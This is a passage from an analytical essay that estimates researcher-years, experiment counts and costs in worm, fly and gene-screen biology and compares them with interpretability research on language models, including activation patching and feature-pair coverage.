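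The gap most likely arises because the 19-minute figure dates from early in the project, before the second round, in which proofreaders went through the remaining segments in order of size and each correction was slow. Experts also rechecked 3,106 segments in the central brain. A rate measured on a project's first finished pieces usually leaves out this later correction and checking. The total of 33 person-years is therefore the better figure for forecasting, and the 11 person-years missing from the lower estimate are a reason to be cautious about any forecast that multiplies an early rate by the number of parts.

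| Map | Neurons | Person-years of proofreading | Time per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain, 2020 | About 25,000 | 50 | 4 hours |
| FlyWire, 2024 | 139,255 | 33 | 28 minutes |
| Male fly nervous system, 2026 | About 166,000 | 44 | 32 minutes |

The neuron count for the male fly comes from *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Dorkenwald and colleagues cite the figure of 50 person-years for the hemibrain, which Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) described in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) cites the same paper for a range of 50 to 100 person-years, so the four hours may be an underestimate.

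Time per neuron seems to have fallen about eightfold between the hemibrain and FlyWire. Better software explains some of this, but the neurons were also smaller, and the work per neuron varies with size even within the same fly. More than half of FlyWire's neurons lie entirely within the parts of the brain that process vision, where the average neuron is 0.69 mm long. The average is 2.13 mm in the central brain, which the hemibrain mostly covers.

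The work per neuron varies more between species. The usual figure for the cubic millimetre of human brain tissue mapped in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* is over 3.5 hours of expert correction per neuron, at least seven times as long as for FlyWire. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years. In the mouse, *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* gives about ten minutes per cell, but only for the dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Correcting the axons, which send signals on and can have thousands of outputs, was a separate and more open-ended job.

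The count also depends on how complete the map must be. FlyWire chose to stop after 33 person-years of proofreading, when about 45% of the receiving ends of synapses had been attached to a neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculate that reaching 50% would require work on more than 700,000 additional fragments. At the 200 fragments a day that Huang and colleagues assume for a similar task, this would add 14 person-years, an increase of over 40%. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, treat the number of corrections that a useful map needs as an open problem.

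All of this labour went into proofreading, which does not explain what the fly's brain does. Dorkenwald and colleagues used the finished map to trace the pathways from the ocelli, three small light sensors on top of the fly's head, to the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. They hypothesised from the wiring that the fly rolls its head and body to turn the ocelli towards light, but this still has to be tested on living flies. A comparison with interpretability can leave out these person-years, as it can those spent on the worm's wiring map.

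### Fifty thousand years without AI

The Substack essay *FlyWire finished the wiring diagram. The function did not follow* gives a much larger number, stating that FlyWire would have taken 50,000 person-years without AI. If that is right, AI multiplied each proofreader's output by about 1,500, and people who hope AI will speed up interpretability would want to cite that figure.

The nearest thing to a first-hand source is Sebastian Seung, one of FlyWire's leaders, who told The Public's Radio that the job would take one person "tens of thousands of years". His remark is consistent with 50,000 years, but it isn't a calculation. Gregory Jefferis, a Cambridge neuroscientist who also worked on the project, told Fortune (2023) that it would take people roughly 2,000 years to trace every neuron by clicking on a computer. Stephen Plaza, project manager for the smaller hemibrain, told The Economist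 that labelling it manually would have taken centuries.

The worm provides a rough check. If John White and Eileen Southgate had both worked full time on its wiring for all 15 years, they would have spent 30 person-years on 302 neurons, or about 200 hours per neuron. At that rate, the fly's brain would take 14,000 person-years. But fly neurons have many more connections. The worm has about 10,000 synapses, and the FlyWire map has 54.5 million. If effort grows with synapses instead of neurons, the fly's brain would take about 160,000 person-years.

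The figure of 50,000 is not absurd if "without AI" means marking paper prints with coloured numbers. Jefferis assumes that people have a computer and tracing software, which is presumably why his figure is 25 times lower. His figure is the better one to use because it is at least clear what the people without AI would be doing. By his estimate, automatic tracing gives a gain of about 60-fold on one well-defined task that had been almost entirely manual.

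### How many people have worked on the worm?

The pessimist's argument is usually about a field rather than a single project, and the records for fields are worse. Worm researchers register their laboratories to keep track of strains, and the registry lists roughly a thousand laboratories. But it doesn't show how many of them study how neurons produce behaviour, and many work on ageing, embryos or gene regulation.

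An estimate therefore needs three guesses: the share of laboratories that work on the question, the number of full-time researchers in each, and the way the field grew. Here are a low and a high version, both starting with two people in 1963, when Brenner wrote his letter:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Worm laboratories today | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share working on neurons and behaviour | 10% | 30% |
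| FTE per laboratory | 3 | 6 |
| FTE today | 300 | 1,800 |
| Growth from 2 FTE in 1963 | Constant percentage | Straight line |
| Researcher-years to 2026 | About 3,700 | About 57,000 |

For straight-line growth, the total is the average of the first and last staffing levels times the number of years. For constant percentage growth it is

researcher-years = (F₁ − F₀) / g, where g = ln(F₁ / F₀) / T

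F₀ and F₁ are the staffing at the start and the end, T is the number of years, and g is the growth rate, here about 8% a year. At that rate, most of the total falls in the last two decades, so the choice of start date has little effect on it.

Estimates of researcher-years depend heavily on the assumed shape of the growth curve, especially for early results. The low curve implies about 12 people in 1985 and 120 researcher-years up to then, by which time biologists had explained the touch response. The high curve implies 630 people and about 7,000 researcher-years. Twelve is probably too few, but 630 is almost certainly far too many for a field that Brenner had started from nothing two decades earlier. The 120 researcher-years cover all work on worm behaviour, of which touch was only a part. Explaining the touch response, the best success in worm research, may therefore have taken as little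 as a few dozen researcher-years, spread over 22 calendar years.

The high version also looks too high for today. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, for any animal, and that adding the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software probably brings the total to no more than 5,000. Emulation is a narrower aim, and many people who study a worm's egg-laying aren't pursuing it. Still, 1,800 people working on the worm alone would equal more than a third of the wider group. The true figure is probably in the lower half of the range, between 4,000 and 20,000 researcher-years.

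### How many people work on interpretability?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the most detailed headcount for interpretability. It lists organisations that do technical AI safety research, with a founding year, category and estimated number of FTE for each. The ten organisations in the interpretability category total 122 FTE.

The list gives staffing for 2025 only, so a total over the years again depends on an assumption about growth. One option is to assume that each organisation has always had its present staff. The other is to assume that it started with one person and grew in a straight line. Counting the founding year and 2025 as full years gives:

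| Founded | Organisations | FTE in 2025 | Researcher-years, constant staffing | Researcher-years, straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic | 40 | 200 | 102.5 |
| 2022 | David Bau's group, Max Tegmark's group | 17 | 68 | 38 |
| 2023 | Timaeus | 8 | 24 | 13.5 |
| 2024 | Goodfire, Transluce, Tilde, Guide Labs, Simplex, Decode Research | 57 | 114 | 63 |
| Total | | 122 | 406 | 217 |

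The constant-staffing model overstates headcount in the early years. It gave about 50 people researching catastrophic risks from AI in 2015, but a reader of the analysis who was around then guessed there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. A straight-line growth model may understate headcount at a start-up that hires most of its staff in its first year.

The staffing figures are what McAleese calls intuitive guesses, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and publications. Anthropic accounts for almost half of the 406 researcher-years, so an error in its figure matters most, and that figure could be too high or too low. The table puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count as interpretability researchers, although some surely work on other things. But one reader was surprised that the number was so small, and McAleese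 conceded that he could be underestimating it because the company had grown so fast.

The interpretability count leaves out Google DeepMind's team, one of the largest, because the table includes it in the 30 FTE listed for DeepMind under miscellaneous safety research. It also leaves out most academics, since a professor with two students on the subject rarely has an organisation to list. Finally, it excludes all work before 2021, including the work on image networks that Olah and others started the field with.

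Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since his first count in 2022, as if he kept finding people he had missed, and suggested by extrapolation that the current list might be 50% to 100% too low. The rise is weaker evidence of an undercount than it seems, because McAleese had also switched from assuming straight-line growth to assuming constant staffing, which raises the early figures without adding anybody. But given who is missing from the list, a correction of that size is reasonable for interpretability, and would raise the 406 to between 609 and 812. This gives a working range of about 220 to 800 researcher-years up to the end of 2025.

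The field has kept growing. With staffing constant at 122 in 2026, the low end rises to about 340 researcher-years by the end of the year. With 21% growth, the annual rate McAleese found for technical safety researchers as a whole, and a true headcount twice the listed one, the high end rises to about 1,100.

On this estimate, worm researchers have put in between 3 and 170 times as much labour as interpretability researchers, using the full range for the worm. In calendar years, worm research has lasted about 12 times as long. The pessimist's "it took the worm sixty years and they still haven't finished" may therefore understate or overstate the effort behind those years. Better numbers for two or three inputs would settle which, and the most useful would be the number of people working on worm behaviour in 1985 and 2005.

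Comparisons with neuroscience as a whole are less sensitive to the exact counts. The Society for Neuroscience, the main professional body, has more than 30,000 members. This is a poor count of researchers because it includes clinicians and students and excludes the many neuroscientists who never joined. But if only a third of the members did research full time, they would contribute 10,000 researcher-years every year, more than ten times what interpretability had received in total by the end of 2025. At that rate, a decade of brain research involves at least a hundred times as much effort as a decade of interpretability.

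### Counting the work of AI

Software did nearly all of the tracing in the fly projects, and AI agents now do part of the research at AI companies. A forecaster can include this labour in the formula for calendar time in one of two ways: count only people and let AI raise their output per researcher-year, or count AI as additional staff working at the old human rate. Doing both counts the same labour twice. For example, FlyWire's proofreading can be entered as 33 person-years at a very high output or, using Jefferis's figure, as 2,000 person-years at the output of manual tracing.

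Counting only people is simpler and usually enough for past projects. It is awkward for forecasts, because output per person changes every few months. Counting AI as staff avoids this problem but requires a rate for converting AI work into human work.

Agents' running time is the worst candidate measure, because an agent's hour has no fixed relation to a person's. In September 2026 Anthropic reported having about 30,000 agents running at once. If they ran day and night for a year, their hours would come to 131,000 researcher-years, more than double the high estimate for six decades of work on worm behaviour. Only a fraction of those agents can have been working on interpretability.

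A better unit is hours replaced, the time a person would have needed for the same tasks. Huang and colleagues use it for Autoproof, a neural network that does part of the proofreading. They trained it on human proofreaders' past decisions about whether two segments belong together, then ran it on about a million loose fragments from the male fly's nervous system that nobody had examined. It attached 200,000 of them with enough confidence for the team to accept the result automatically. A proofreader handles about 200 such fragments a day, so the same work would have taken one person about 1,000 working days, or four person-years.

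The team checked a random sample of 2,000 proposed attachments by hand and set the threshold so that fewer than 3% of the accepted ones should be wrong. Weighting by correct attachments instead of hours would therefore change the estimate of four person-years very little. But proofreading is meant to make the map more complete, and the 200,000 attachments raised the share of synapses with an identified neuron on both sides by only 1.3 percentage points. Proofreaders deal with the fragments that contain the most synapses first, so Autoproof was left with the least valuable part of the job. No one was going to pay people to spend four person-years on it. Autoproof did the equivalent of four person-years of work on these fragments, but adding that to the 44 person-years that people spent on the same fly would exaggerate its contribution.

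The two weightings give very different credit for open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents took on the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Weighting by hours replaced would credit the agents with all the time a person would have spent on that engineering, while weighting by accepted results would give them no credit.

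Zero is probably too harsh, since a rejected attempt may leave behind usable code, and two cases are very few. I would still weight by accepted results in a conversion, because the other side of the formula, the work required, consists of results. A field doesn't get closer to explaining a network by completing many hours' worth of rejected analysis. The time that people spend on checking has to come off as well:

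AI researcher-years = (accepted results / results per human researcher-year) − researcher-years spent checking

Suppose agents produce 100 findings in a year, and the researchers who check them accept 10. Checking all 100 takes one researcher-year. A researcher working alone produces 4 acceptable findings a year, so the 10 accepted findings would have taken 2.5 researcher-years. Subtracting the year spent checking, the agents contributed 1.5 researcher-years. Counting the time a researcher would have needed to produce all 100 findings would instead give 25 researcher-years.

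Accepted findings vary in size, and a forecaster can raise the total by accepting smaller ones. Reviewers who face hundreds of findings may also become less strict, which would look like a rise in AI productivity. With Autoproof, proofreaders could look at an image and usually agree whether two fragments belonged together. Interpretability has fewer such tests, so a count of accepted findings in that field depends more on who reviews them.

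The hardest case will be Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described in August 2026, because such agents work on the same sort of problem that the forecast is about. Counting each one as a person and adding it to the 122 FTE would make the forecast depend mainly on how many copies the company chose to run. A usable entry would give the number of their findings that people outside the project have relied on and the hours other researchers spent checking them.

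## Counting experiments and what each one reveals

Researcher-years measure the labour that goes into a project. The next step is to count the experiments done with that labour, where an experiment means one intervention and its readout. Published counts often use a different unit, which can change the total by a factor of hundreds.

The number of experiments in the largest set of interventions on worm neurons depends on what counts as one experiment. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, bred worms whose neurons fire under purple light and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron in the worm's head every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, and filmed the others. If each stimulation is an experiment, they ran at most 80 per worm, or 9,040 in 113 worms. Counting animals instead gives 113, counting the different neurons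 stimulated gives at most 188, and counting pairs of a stimulated and an observed neuron gives 23,433.

Each of these numbers is correct, but a forecaster who counts pairs in one field and animals in the other introduces a 200-fold error into the comparison.

### Perturbing every neuron in the worm

The 23,433 pairs are 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Randi and colleagues observed each pair between 1 and 59 times. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed their test for a functional connection, which required the second neuron to respond consistently when they stimulated the first. Many of the rest also failed the test for having no connection. The same stimulation often produced a response in one trial and none in the next, and sometimes the response changed direction.

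The experiments still revealed things the wiring map does not contain. A model built from the map predicted the measured responses poorly, partly because some neurons communicate by releasing molecules that drift to other cells without a direct connection. The measured responses were also better than the map at predicting what the neurons do when nobody stimulates them.

Haspel and colleagues, who want to build a working model of the whole worm, propose a much bigger version of this work. In the 2024 version of their proposal, an automated system pushes paralysed worms through fine channels onto a microscope stage, ten at a time. They estimate that one such setup, running continuously, could process about 50,000 worms a year, roughly ten times as many as in recent behavioural studies. They consider this clearly enough to measure "all pairwise stimulations", which they put at about 90,000.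 The number follows from the 302 neurons, each paired with the 301 others:

302 × 301 = 90,902 ordered pairs

90,902 pairs / 50,000 worms per year ≈ 1.8 setup-years, at one pair per worm

Haspel and colleagues also write that researchers could densely sample the inputs to every neuron "within a single year". At one pair per worm, that would take two setups, fewer than the several they expect to run in parallel.

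But the 1.8-year figure depends on what counts as a pair. If a pair means stimulating neuron A and observing neuron B, then one stimulation of A shows the responses of all 301 other neurons, provided the microscope records them all, and 302 stimulations would cover every pair once. If it means stimulating A and B together, every pair needs its own experiment, but A with B is the same experiment as B with A. That leaves 45,451 pairs, which would take 0.9 setup-years.

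Joint stimulation matters because a neuron may respond only when two signals arrive together, which stimulating one neuron at a time will never show. It is also the least efficient part of the proposed design. Aiming light at two chosen cells is expensive, so Haspel and colleagues suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light, and illuminating the whole animal. They expect about 80% of worms to have one, two or three sensitive neurons. If every neuron has the same independent chance, the binomial distribution gives 72%, with 13% having none and 14% having four or more.

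About 27% of worms would have exactly two sensitive neurons, or 13,600 worms a year. Because the pairs are random, some would repeat, and these worms would cover only about 26% of the 45,451 pairs in a year. Worms with three or more sensitive neurons would add information about further pairs, but researchers would have to work out which neurons caused the response. Even counting those worms, about 11% of pairs would not come up in the first year. More setups would solve this, so the proposal remains feasible, but "one pair per worm" is optimistic.

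### Thousands of genes at a time

Geneticists can run far more experiments because they can put thousands of different interventions in the same dish. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) used a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR that turns a gene down without cutting it. Each cell carries a genetic label for the targeted gene, so researchers can mix all the cells, then sequence each one to read its label and measure the activity of its other genes.

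Their largest screen targeted 9,866 genes in a line of leukaemia cells. Over three screens they kept more than 2.5 million cells, typically over 100 for each intervention. In the largest screen, 2,987 of the 9,608 interventions in the main analysis (31.1%) changed the overall pattern of gene activity, as did 11 of 585 control interventions (1.9%), which targeted no gene. If the real interventions produced false positives at the same rate, up to about 180 of the 2,987 effects would be spurious.

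A screen of this kind reveals an unusual amount per experiment. According to *A genome-wide atlas of human cell morphology*, researchers usually have to choose between covering the whole genome and measuring anything more complicated than whether cells grow or die. Replogle and colleagues used the more detailed measurements to guess what little-known genes do. They picked ten genes whose removal produced the same pattern as removing genes for building ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. When they tested the ten directly, nine affected ribosome production.

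Datasets have since grown quickly, at least in number of cells. Tahoe-100M, which Vevo Therapeutics released in 2025, covers 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines under 1,100 drug treatments. It has 40 times as many cells as the 2022 screens, but they are divided among 55,000 combinations of treatment and cell line, with about 1,800 cells for each. X-Atlas/Orion, also from 2025, has eight million cells but is closer to a direct successor to the 2022 screens, because researchers at Xaira Therapeutics reduced the activity of nearly every human protein-coding gene in two cell lines.

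Yeast has the most complete set of paired interventions. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, used robots to breed about 23 million strains with two mutations each and measured how well they grew. Two genes interact if the double mutant grows better or worse than the single mutants would suggest. The usual score is

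ε = f(AB) − f(A) × f(B)

where f is growth relative to normal yeast. If one mutation reduces growth to 0.8 and the other to 0.9, the expected value for both is 0.72. A double mutant that grows at 0.50 has ε = −0.22, a negative interaction. The team found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. These totals depend on the cutoff, and Costanzo and colleagues offer three with their data, from lenient to stringent, because a stricter cutoff removes false interactions but loses real ones.

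The 23 million strains cover 5,416 genes, which can form only 14.7 million pairs, so at least a third of the strains repeat a pair of genes that another strain covers. This is because many essential genes appear in several mutant versions, and the team tested some pairs twice with the roles of the two strains reversed.

| Target | Individuals measured | Different interventions | Share with a detected effect |
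|---|---|---|---|
| Worm neurons | 113 worms | At most 188 | 6% of observed pairs |
| Human genes | Over 2.5 million cells, in three screens | 9,866 in the largest screen | 31% of interventions |
| Yeast gene pairs | About 23 million strains | At most 14.7 million | About 4% of strains |

### How fast neural recording has grown

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once limits how much they learn from one intervention in a brain. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) looks back at the standard estimate of how fast this number grows, published by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording in 2011. They collected 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number had doubled every 7.4 years. They expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and such recordings are now routine.

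Stevenson later lowered the doubling time to 6 years, although the Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about 7. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) gets 4.5 years from a model that gives more weight to the largest recordings, and a current doubling time of 3.6 years from one that lets progress speed up. Stevenson then tried slightly different models and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) has the most recent fit, which uses recordings made after 1990 and treats electrodes and imaging separately.

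| Data and model | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 2011 survey | 7.4 years | 2.6-fold |
| Electrodes, recordings after 1990 | 5.2 years | 3.8-fold |
| Electrodes, accelerating curve | 3.6 years | 6.9-fold |
| Imaging, recordings after 1990 | 1.6 years | 76-fold |

The imaging figure needs the most caution. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) note in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* that imaging more cells makes recordings slower, noisier or shallower. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) adds that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have diversified. One correction is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of useful measurements per second, so that 1,000 neurons measured 200 times a second count the same as 20,000 measured 10 times a second.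 Zanichelli and colleagues, who cap the rate at 200, estimate that recordings have improved about 100-fold since 2008, which over 17 years is a doubling about every two and a half years.

Understanding grows more slowly than any of these numbers. Stevenson and Kording also asked how well the activity of the other neurons in a recording predicts when a given neuron will fire. Musacchio explains that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Going from 100 neurons to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step adds ten times as many cells. Models that treat each neuron separately gain nothing from a larger recording. The logarithmic relationship comes from recordings that missed most of a neuron's inputs, so it may not hold for the worm, where researchers can hope to see nearly all of them.

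### Patching a neural network

Researchers' standard intervention on a neural network is activation patching. To find out which parts of a language model work out that Dallas is in Texas, they would:

1. run the model on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and save all its internal values;
2. run it on the same question about Oakland, which is in California;
3. run the Oakland question again, but replace one internal value with the saved value from the Dallas question;
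4. measure how far the answer moves from "Sacramento" towards "Austin".

A common score is the log-probability of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento". The effect of the patch is then

effect = (patched score − Oakland score) / (Dallas score − Oakland score)

If the score is 4 for Dallas, −4 for Oakland and −2 after the patch, the replaced value accounts for a quarter of the difference. The patch can also replace a group of values, such as the output of one layer.

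Each patch is one experiment and needs its own run of the model, or forward pass. Forward passes are cheap, but a million internal values still need a million of them. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates all these effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one on each question, provide the values to compare. The backward pass works from the output towards the input and calculates how much a tiny change in each internal value would change the score. For internal value i, the estimate is

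change in score ≈ (Dallas value of i − Oakland value of i) × slope of the score with respect to i

This is a straight-line approximation, so it fails when the score doesn't change linearly with the value. Suppose the score stays constant until a value passes 3, then rises by 1 for each further unit. The Oakland value is 0 and the Dallas value is 5. The slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but replacing the Oakland value with the Dallas value raises the score by 2.

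In 2024, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two common causes of missed effects. The first occurs in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model uses. When attention is almost entirely on one word, small changes have almost no effect, but large ones might. The second occurs when a part affects the answer both directly and through later parts, and the two effects nearly cancel. A small error in estimating either effect can then cause the method to miss the part altogether. Their improved version, AtP*, corrects for both problems but requires some extra computation.

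Relevance patching, which Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching but replaces the slopes with more stable rules for passing credit backwards through the network. The team compared both methods with real patches in GPT-2 Large, an older language model. For the outputs of one type of layer, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

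In 2025 Anthropic used a different method, attribution graphs, which produced the Dallas example. Its researchers replace part of the model with a more interpretable substitute made of features, and hold the attention pattern fixed for a given prompt. The direct effects of features on each other are then linear, so the researchers can calculate them exactly. But the calculations are exact only for the substitute, so the researchers still have to intervene on the original model to check the result.

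Estimated effects should therefore not count as experiments. With a correlation of 0.006, a million estimates contain almost no information about the results of a million patches. Estimates are useful to researchers for choosing which patches to make, but only the patches they then make should count.

### Noise and repetition

A single trial in biology is rarely conclusive. The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. If a worm researcher needs 20 trials to be confident about one neuron's effect, 10,000 stimulations produce 500 usable results. Testing all the worm's neuron pairs with 20 trials each would take 36 setup-years instead of 1.8 if each trial needed a new worm.

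An interpretability researcher who repeats a patch on the same prompt gets practically the same number every time, so one run of each is enough, and 10,000 different patches produce 10,000 usable results. But those results apply only to that prompt. DeepMind's researchers found with Chinchilla that a component that matters for one wording may not matter for another, so researchers need to repeat each patch on many prompts, as biologists repeat an experiment on many animals.

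Similar prompts are also worth less than different ones. If the results of n experiments all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth only

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent experiments. A hundred prompts that differ only in the name of the city might have a correlation of 0.5, which makes them worth about two. Adding more prompts of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

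The gene screens show the same problem with real data. Replogle and colleagues compared how the interventions grouped together in each of their screens. The correlation between groupings was 0.82 for leukaemia cells sampled after six and eight days, but only 0.37 between leukaemia cells and a line of eye cells. The later leukaemia screen therefore mostly confirmed the earlier one, while the eye-cell screen showed how much of the result was specific to leukaemia cells.

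No single discount applies to every dataset, so a forecaster has to estimate one for each. The discount will usually be larger for interpretability than the lack of noise suggests, because researchers can easily run the same test on a thousand similar prompts.

### Nine hundred trillion pairs

Even a perfectly clean experiment reveals less about a system that has more to test. The 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet can form

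30,000,000 × 29,999,999 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs

At a million tests a second, testing each pair once on a single prompt would take 9 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 28 years. The worm has about 10 billion times fewer pairs.

As in the worm, a researcher who changes one feature can observe all the others at the same time, so 30 million interventions would cover every ordered pair. At a million interventions a second, that would take 30 seconds. But changing one feature at a time does not reveal features that matter only in combination. At the same rate, changing every pair of features together would take 14 years, and changing every set of three would take about 140 million years. Even in yeast, the genes combined in the 23 million double mutants form about 26 billion possible triples.

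The usual reply is that hardly any of these combinations ever occur. Anthropic's researchers reported that, on average, fewer than 300 of the features were active per token (a word or piece of a word). Three hundred active features form 89,700 ordered pairs, about as many as in the worm. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about a tenth of a second.

This reply greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a different set of features is active at each token. Testing all active pairs at a million tokens would take about a day and cover at most 0.01% of the 9 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Many of the remaining pairs may never be active together, but some will be active only in rare situations, and a safety researcher may care most about those. The 30 million features also come from a single layer of the model, so a full list would be longer.

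A second reply is that exhaustive testing is unnecessary. Researchers explained the worm's touch response by killing a few well-chosen cells, and the yeast data suggest a general reason why researchers can choose well. Costanzo and colleagues found that negative interactions tend to connect genes with related functions, so other information about function could help predict these interactions. Essential genes also had five times as many interactions as other genes, so a researcher with a limited budget could start with the essential ones.

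In the best case, a search through 30 million features takes only 25 experiments. If exactly one feature is necessary for some behaviour, a researcher can switch off half of them, see whether the behaviour disappears, and keep halving the group that contains the necessary feature until one is left (2²⁵ is about 34 million). But this assumes that the behaviour disappears when the group switched off contains the necessary feature, and not otherwise. Switching off 15 million features would probably destroy almost any behaviour, and self-repair can hide the loss of a part that normally matters. Real searches need somewhere between 25 and 9 × 10¹⁴ experiments, and nobody can say in general where in that range.

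### Coverage as a corrected measure

A better measure than the raw count is coverage, the share of relevant interactions that researchers test in a year:

coverage per year = (E × k × u × q) / R

E is the number of interventions per year, and k is the number of relevant interactions each one tests. u is the share of these tests that do not repeat earlier ones, and q is the share of those new tests that are reliable enough to settle the question. R is the total number of relevant interactions, which depends on the goal.

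Randi and colleagues observed 23,433 of the worm's 90,902 ordered pairs of neurons, or 26%. Assuming that all pairs are relevant and that the work took three years, they covered about 9% a year. Counting only the 1,310 pairs that passed the test for a connection gives 0.5% a year, but this is too strict because a pair that reliably shows no connection is also settled. The true figure therefore lies between the two.

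Suppose interpretability researchers make 10 million real patches on features a year, which is an invented number. Suppose also, generously, that each patch reliably tests the effect on all 299 other features active at the same token, and that none repeats an earlier test. The researchers would then test about 3 billion pairs a year. Their goal could be to cover every pair of the 30 million features, or to explain one behaviour using 10,000 tokens of relevant text and ignoring interactions between tokens.

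| Relevant interactions | R | Tested per year | Coverage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm: all pairs, observed at least once | 90,902 | 7,800 | 9% |
| Worm: all pairs, connection confirmed | 90,902 | 440 | 0.5% |
| Network: all pairs of features | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁹ | 0.0003% |
| Network: active pairs for one behaviour | 9 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | Complete in under four months |

The interpretability researchers in this example run about 3,300 times as many experiments per year as the worm researchers. They are about 26,000 times slower at covering all pairs, but they finish the narrower task within the year. The choice of R changes the result by a factor of a million, far more than any plausible error in the number of experiments.

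A forecaster should therefore fix the goal first and use the same kind of goal for both fields, for example by comparing one behaviour of a language model with the worm's touch response. In the formula for calendar time, the work required is then R, and output per researcher-year is the number of new, reliable tests one researcher completes. However, coverage measures only how much of the system researchers have tested, and they still have to interpret the results.

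## Measuring cost per intervention and per mapped part

The number of experiments a field can run depends partly on what each one costs. Cost also includes resources that headcounts leave out, such as microscopes, chemicals and computer time. But two accurate cost figures for the same experiment can differ a thousandfold if only one includes the price of building the equipment.

### Building the equipment and using it once more

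A fixed cost is the price of building an instrument or a method. A marginal cost is what one more use adds. Over a project with n uses,

average cost = fixed cost / n + marginal cost

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on a microscope and $10 on each experiment. The average cost per experiment is $10,010 after 100 experiments and $20 after 100,000. A forecaster who compares the $10,010 with the marginal cost of an intervention on a neural network overstates the relative cost of biology about a thousandfold, because the marginal cost of the biological experiment is only $10.

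*A proposal for a coordinated effort for the determination of brainwide neuroanatomical connectivity* (2009) set out a plan to trace the long-range connections of the mouse brain with 10,000 injections. Supplies would cost about $200 per experiment and data storage $100, but the whole project would cost $19.5 million, or $1,950 per experiment. Salaries of about $2.5 million a year account for much of the difference, adding $1,000 per experiment at the planned rate of 2,500 experiments a year.

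Whether salaries count as fixed depends on the amount of extra work. One extra injection needs no new staff, but another 10,000 would occupy the whole team for four more years. Forecasts of how long a field will take involve large amounts of extra work, so salaries usually belong in the marginal cost.

Idle equipment also raises the average cost. A fast electron microscope costs about $4 million, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), and Zanichelli and colleagues put maintenance over three to five years at about as much as the purchase. Such a machine would cost about $230 an hour if it ran day and night for four years. If it ran a tenth of the time, each hour of use would cost about $2,300, within the $1,000 to $5,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues give for real facilities.

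### From $16,500 to $100 per neuron

Biology's best long-run figures for cost per mapped part are the costs of reconstructing a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. Both figures are in 2025 prices and cover the whole process, from preparing and slicing the tissue to scanning, tracing and proofreading. They are best estimates, and the current costs come from experts' judgement.

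The worm figure passes a rough check. It implies a total of about $5 million for 302 neurons, or about $166,000 per person-year if White and Southgate spent 30 person-years on the map. That is plausible for staff and equipment together.

US consumer prices roughly tripled between 1986 and 2025, so mapping the worm cost about $5,600 per neuron in 1986 dollars. Comparing that unadjusted figure with today's $100 would give a 56-fold fall instead of a 165-fold one.

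A 165-fold fall over 39 years averages 3.7-fold per decade, but it was not steady. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons describes a long pause after the worm map, with big improvements only from the 2010s. He puts the fruit fly at about $214 per neuron.

Some of the fall also comes from the choice of animal. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and correcting the nearby branches of one difficult mouse axon takes about 40 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this costs $400 with outsourced proofreaders earning $10 an hour, and say customers of a reconstruction service may pay $500 to $1,000. At $50 an hour, the same labour would cost $2,000.

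The cost also rises steeply as a map nears completion. Huang and colleagues found that automation could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading step for 20% of the cost. The last 10% of the value therefore takes 80% of the money, making it 36 times as expensive per unit as the rest. A cost per neuron is hard to interpret without knowing how complete the neurons are.

### The one-dollar neuron

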